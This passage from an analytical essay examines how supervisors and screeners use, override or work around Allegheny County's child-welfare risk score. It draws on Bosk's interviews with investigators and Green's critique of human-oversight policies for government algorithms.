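In 2019, the county considered giving the score to more people. It planned to explore whether the manager overseeing investigations should use it to set response times and staffing, whether investigative supervisors should see it, and whether it could replace the state-required risk assessment. The department acknowledged the danger of "reinforcing our own system behavior". If investigators saw the score, a cutoff chosen for the hotline could influence decisions well after the screening supervisor had finished with the case.

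### A system that let workers raise the risk but not lower it

Emily Bosk's research on Structured Decision Making, a family of checklists, shows what can happen when managers and lawmakers leave less room to disagree with a score. For her dissertation, *All Unhappy Families* (2015), Bosk interviewed 66 child protection investigators, treatment workers and supervisors in two unnamed states. They made their decisions after the hotline stage, but faced much the same conflict between a score and a worker's judgment.

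The developers of the checklists state that the assessments do not make decisions and that workers should test the results against their own judgment. But the law in "State A" required workers to use the checklists, and state policy tied what happened next in a case to the risk level. Workers could raise the risk level but not lower it. About two thirds of the workers there said they used the risk assessment to decide what to do.

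One worker, whom Bosk calls Angela, investigated a father who had hit his child and left a bruise. He had recently married a woman with a long history with the agency. Angela expected him to be placed in a lower category and filled out a separate assessment for him alone. But the agency still put him in the higher category because of his wife's history, and his name went on the state's registry of perpetrators.

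Having a supervisor didn't necessarily help. Some workers said supervision reinforced the score's authority when it could have been used to resolve disagreements. Another worker, Casey, had to take a mother to court because of a high score, even though the mother was eager to accept help. The agency had taken away Casey's discretion to lower the risk level, so she planned to ask the judge to dismiss the case.

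Bosk also found that white male workers and those with more than eight years of experience tended to say they adjusted the tool to fit decisions they had already made. Black, female and less experienced workers were more likely to say they relied on it to decide what to do. These patterns come from interviews and aren't measured effects on cases, but together with Cheng and Chouldechova's findings, they suggest that workers with the same formal authority may differ a lot in how willing they are to use it.

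Bosk and Feely (2020), in *The goldilocks problem*, emphasize state policy more than individual workers. They argue that the checklists give little guidance for when the score and a worker's judgment conflict, so each state handles these conflicts in its own way. Allegheny's arrangement is much looser than State A's, since its supervisors can override the default in both directions. Both systems lean toward intervention, because it is easier to add concern about a family than to remove it.

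### Sorting calls before the score arrives

Workers can also use discretion at points the rules don't cover. Allegheny's clearest example is from late 2017, when screeners sorted calls into piles before running the tool, based on how serious the allegations sounded.

Lipsky's theory fits this episode closely. The workers invented a routine to cope with pressure, and for a while it was the screening policy. The rule on high scores still applied, but the workers' sorting had already determined which children the county would consider first by the time a referral in the "likely not serious" pile was scored.

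Supervisor approval was a poor safeguard against this because it came at the end of the process. A supervisor could approve every final decision properly without affecting the delay. The county's leaders had formal authority over the process but didn't know how it really worked until they found out about the sorting.

The county's response returned some of that discretion to supervisors by letting them monitor each referral's progress. A chart in the FAQ shows how long referrals waited for a first score and for a decision over 42 weeks, from the end of 2017 to October 2018. This kind of monitoring can catch referrals that haven't been scored yet, which override counts leave out because a referral must be scored before anyone can override its flag.

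Sorting referrals by allegation may have been reasonable. There were too few people to process every call, so someone had to decide which ones to handle first, and the allegation was the information staff had immediately. But the tool is supposed to help most when the allegation sounds minor and the family's history sounds more serious, and sorting by allegation put those referrals last.

Screeners can influence a case less visibly before the score appears, for example by choosing allegation categories and which relatives to add. Classifying a report as CPS or GPS has an even larger effect, because the county must investigate every CPS report. Bosk concludes that workers find other ways to affect outcomes when formal procedures exclude their judgment. If Allegheny made overrides much harder to obtain, it should expect screeners to act on more of their disagreement during these earlier steps,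 where supervisors and analysts would have more trouble seeing it.

### Does the power to override make the system accountable?

The county answers concerns about the tool by saying in the FAQ that its supervisors have "full discretion" over screening decisions and by citing how often they decline to investigate flagged referrals. The implied argument is that a person is accountable for every decision because a person can reject any flag.

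The argument holds only if supervisors have the time and information to review a flag and can recognize a mistaken one. They also must not face much worse consequences for one kind of mistake than for the other, and they must leave a record that others can check.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) challenges this kind of argument in general. Of the 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. The 14 include the county's statements about the AFST. Green argues that such policies make flawed tools seem safe to use and assume, with little evidence, that people can oversee algorithms well.

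Most of the laws in Green's survey are from outside the United States. The American exceptions are a federal bill and a Washington State law on facial recognition, and neither protects an Allegheny supervisor's right to decline a flag. That right appears in the survey only as county policy, which the county could narrow, as it considered doing in 2019. The survey covers rules only up to about 2021, so later legislation could have strengthened the right.

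Rough estimates suggest that the county could thoroughly review flagged referrals without a large increase in staff. At the 2017 volume of GPS referrals, with a quarter of them flagged, repeating the screener's 30 to 60 minutes of work on each flagged referral would take roughly 1,500 to 2,900 hours a year, or one to two full-time supervisors. Doing the same for every GPS referral would take three to seven.

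The supervisor has limited information because they haven't spoken to the caller and the high-risk notice doesn't explain what produced the score. Green argues that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is right can be harder than making a prediction from scratch, so an agency may be giving its staff a harder job than they had before.

The county's high override rate shows that someone at the hotline disagreed with the flags, but not whether supervisors exercised independent judgment. Supervisors could have declined more than a third of flagged referrals by signing whatever the screeners recommended, without reading anything. Answering the question would require the county to publish how often supervisors rejected a screener's recommendation.

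Much of Green's evidence on whether people can recognize an algorithm's mistakes comes from outside child welfare. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. In experiments, people relied on inaccurate predictions and discounted accurate ones. Explaining how the algorithm reached its result often didn't help, and sometimes made people trust wrong results more.

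Green acknowledges that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found Allegheny staff overriding many errors. The hotline also differs from a courtroom because screeners and supervisors have a fresh report about the family in addition to its records, which is some reason to expect better overrides from them than from the people in Green's examples. But the later version of that study is less encouraging about mistaken flags. Supervisors declined 39% of flagged referrals under Version 1, but that figure can't show that they declined the right ones, since they could have produced it by choosing at random.

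Green would draw a harsher conclusion from the 39%. Green argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm only because people will often overrule it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. That goes too far for a score that predicts only removal from home, since a supervisor can accept the prediction and still see no use in an investigation. The criticism is fairer when applied to the default, which treats a high chance of removal as sufficient reason to investigate unless someone objects.

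If a child is hurt after an override, the supervisor's written reason will be easy to find. A needless investigation leaves no such document, and hotline staff are unlikely to hear about the family's distress. The procedure therefore strongly suggests that supervisors face more blame for the first mistake than for the second, which fits the pressure that workers described to Kawakami and colleagues. The FAQ doesn't mention discipline for either mistake.

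Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed its operators. Green argues that human oversight lets leaders take credit when a tool succeeds and blame frontline staff when it fails. In Allegheny, a supervisor described as having "full discretion" could be held solely responsible for a decision that managers shaped through the cutoff, the default and the monthly count.

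Larimer County's teams spread that responsibility more widely. *Better Together?* reports that the supervisor usually looked up the score but the whole team made the decision. Sharing the decision also makes it harder to say who was responsible.

Supervisors declined 39% of flagged referrals under Version 1, so the county can fairly reply that they can't have been too frightened to use their discretion. That reply is less convincing for 2019 and 2020, when they declined only 18% of flagged child episodes. Neither rate can show whether fear influenced the decisions to comply.

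The county documents and reviews overrides, which gives it a fuller record than many agencies could produce for the decisions staff used to make by phone. But the reviewers work for the same leadership that chose the cutoff and wanted staff decisions to agree with it more often. The family has no part in the review, and the caseworker who visits the home can't see the score.

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Allegheny did part of this when it commissioned an ethical review before launch, held public meetings and spent about a third of the project's $1.2 million cost on two outside evaluations. It did not first test whether written reasons and a supervisor's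 approval lead to better decisions, and Green lists both among the measures researchers still need to evaluate.

In *What Counts?*, Bosk (2016) suggests having expert committees review requests to override a risk score, along with procedures that let workers lower a score as well as raise it. Sending every Allegheny override to a committee would slow urgent decisions and take even more discretion away from the hotline. A committee could instead review a sample after the fact, provided the sample included flagged referrals that supervisors accepted, since the county currently doesn't require anyone to give a reason for those decisions.
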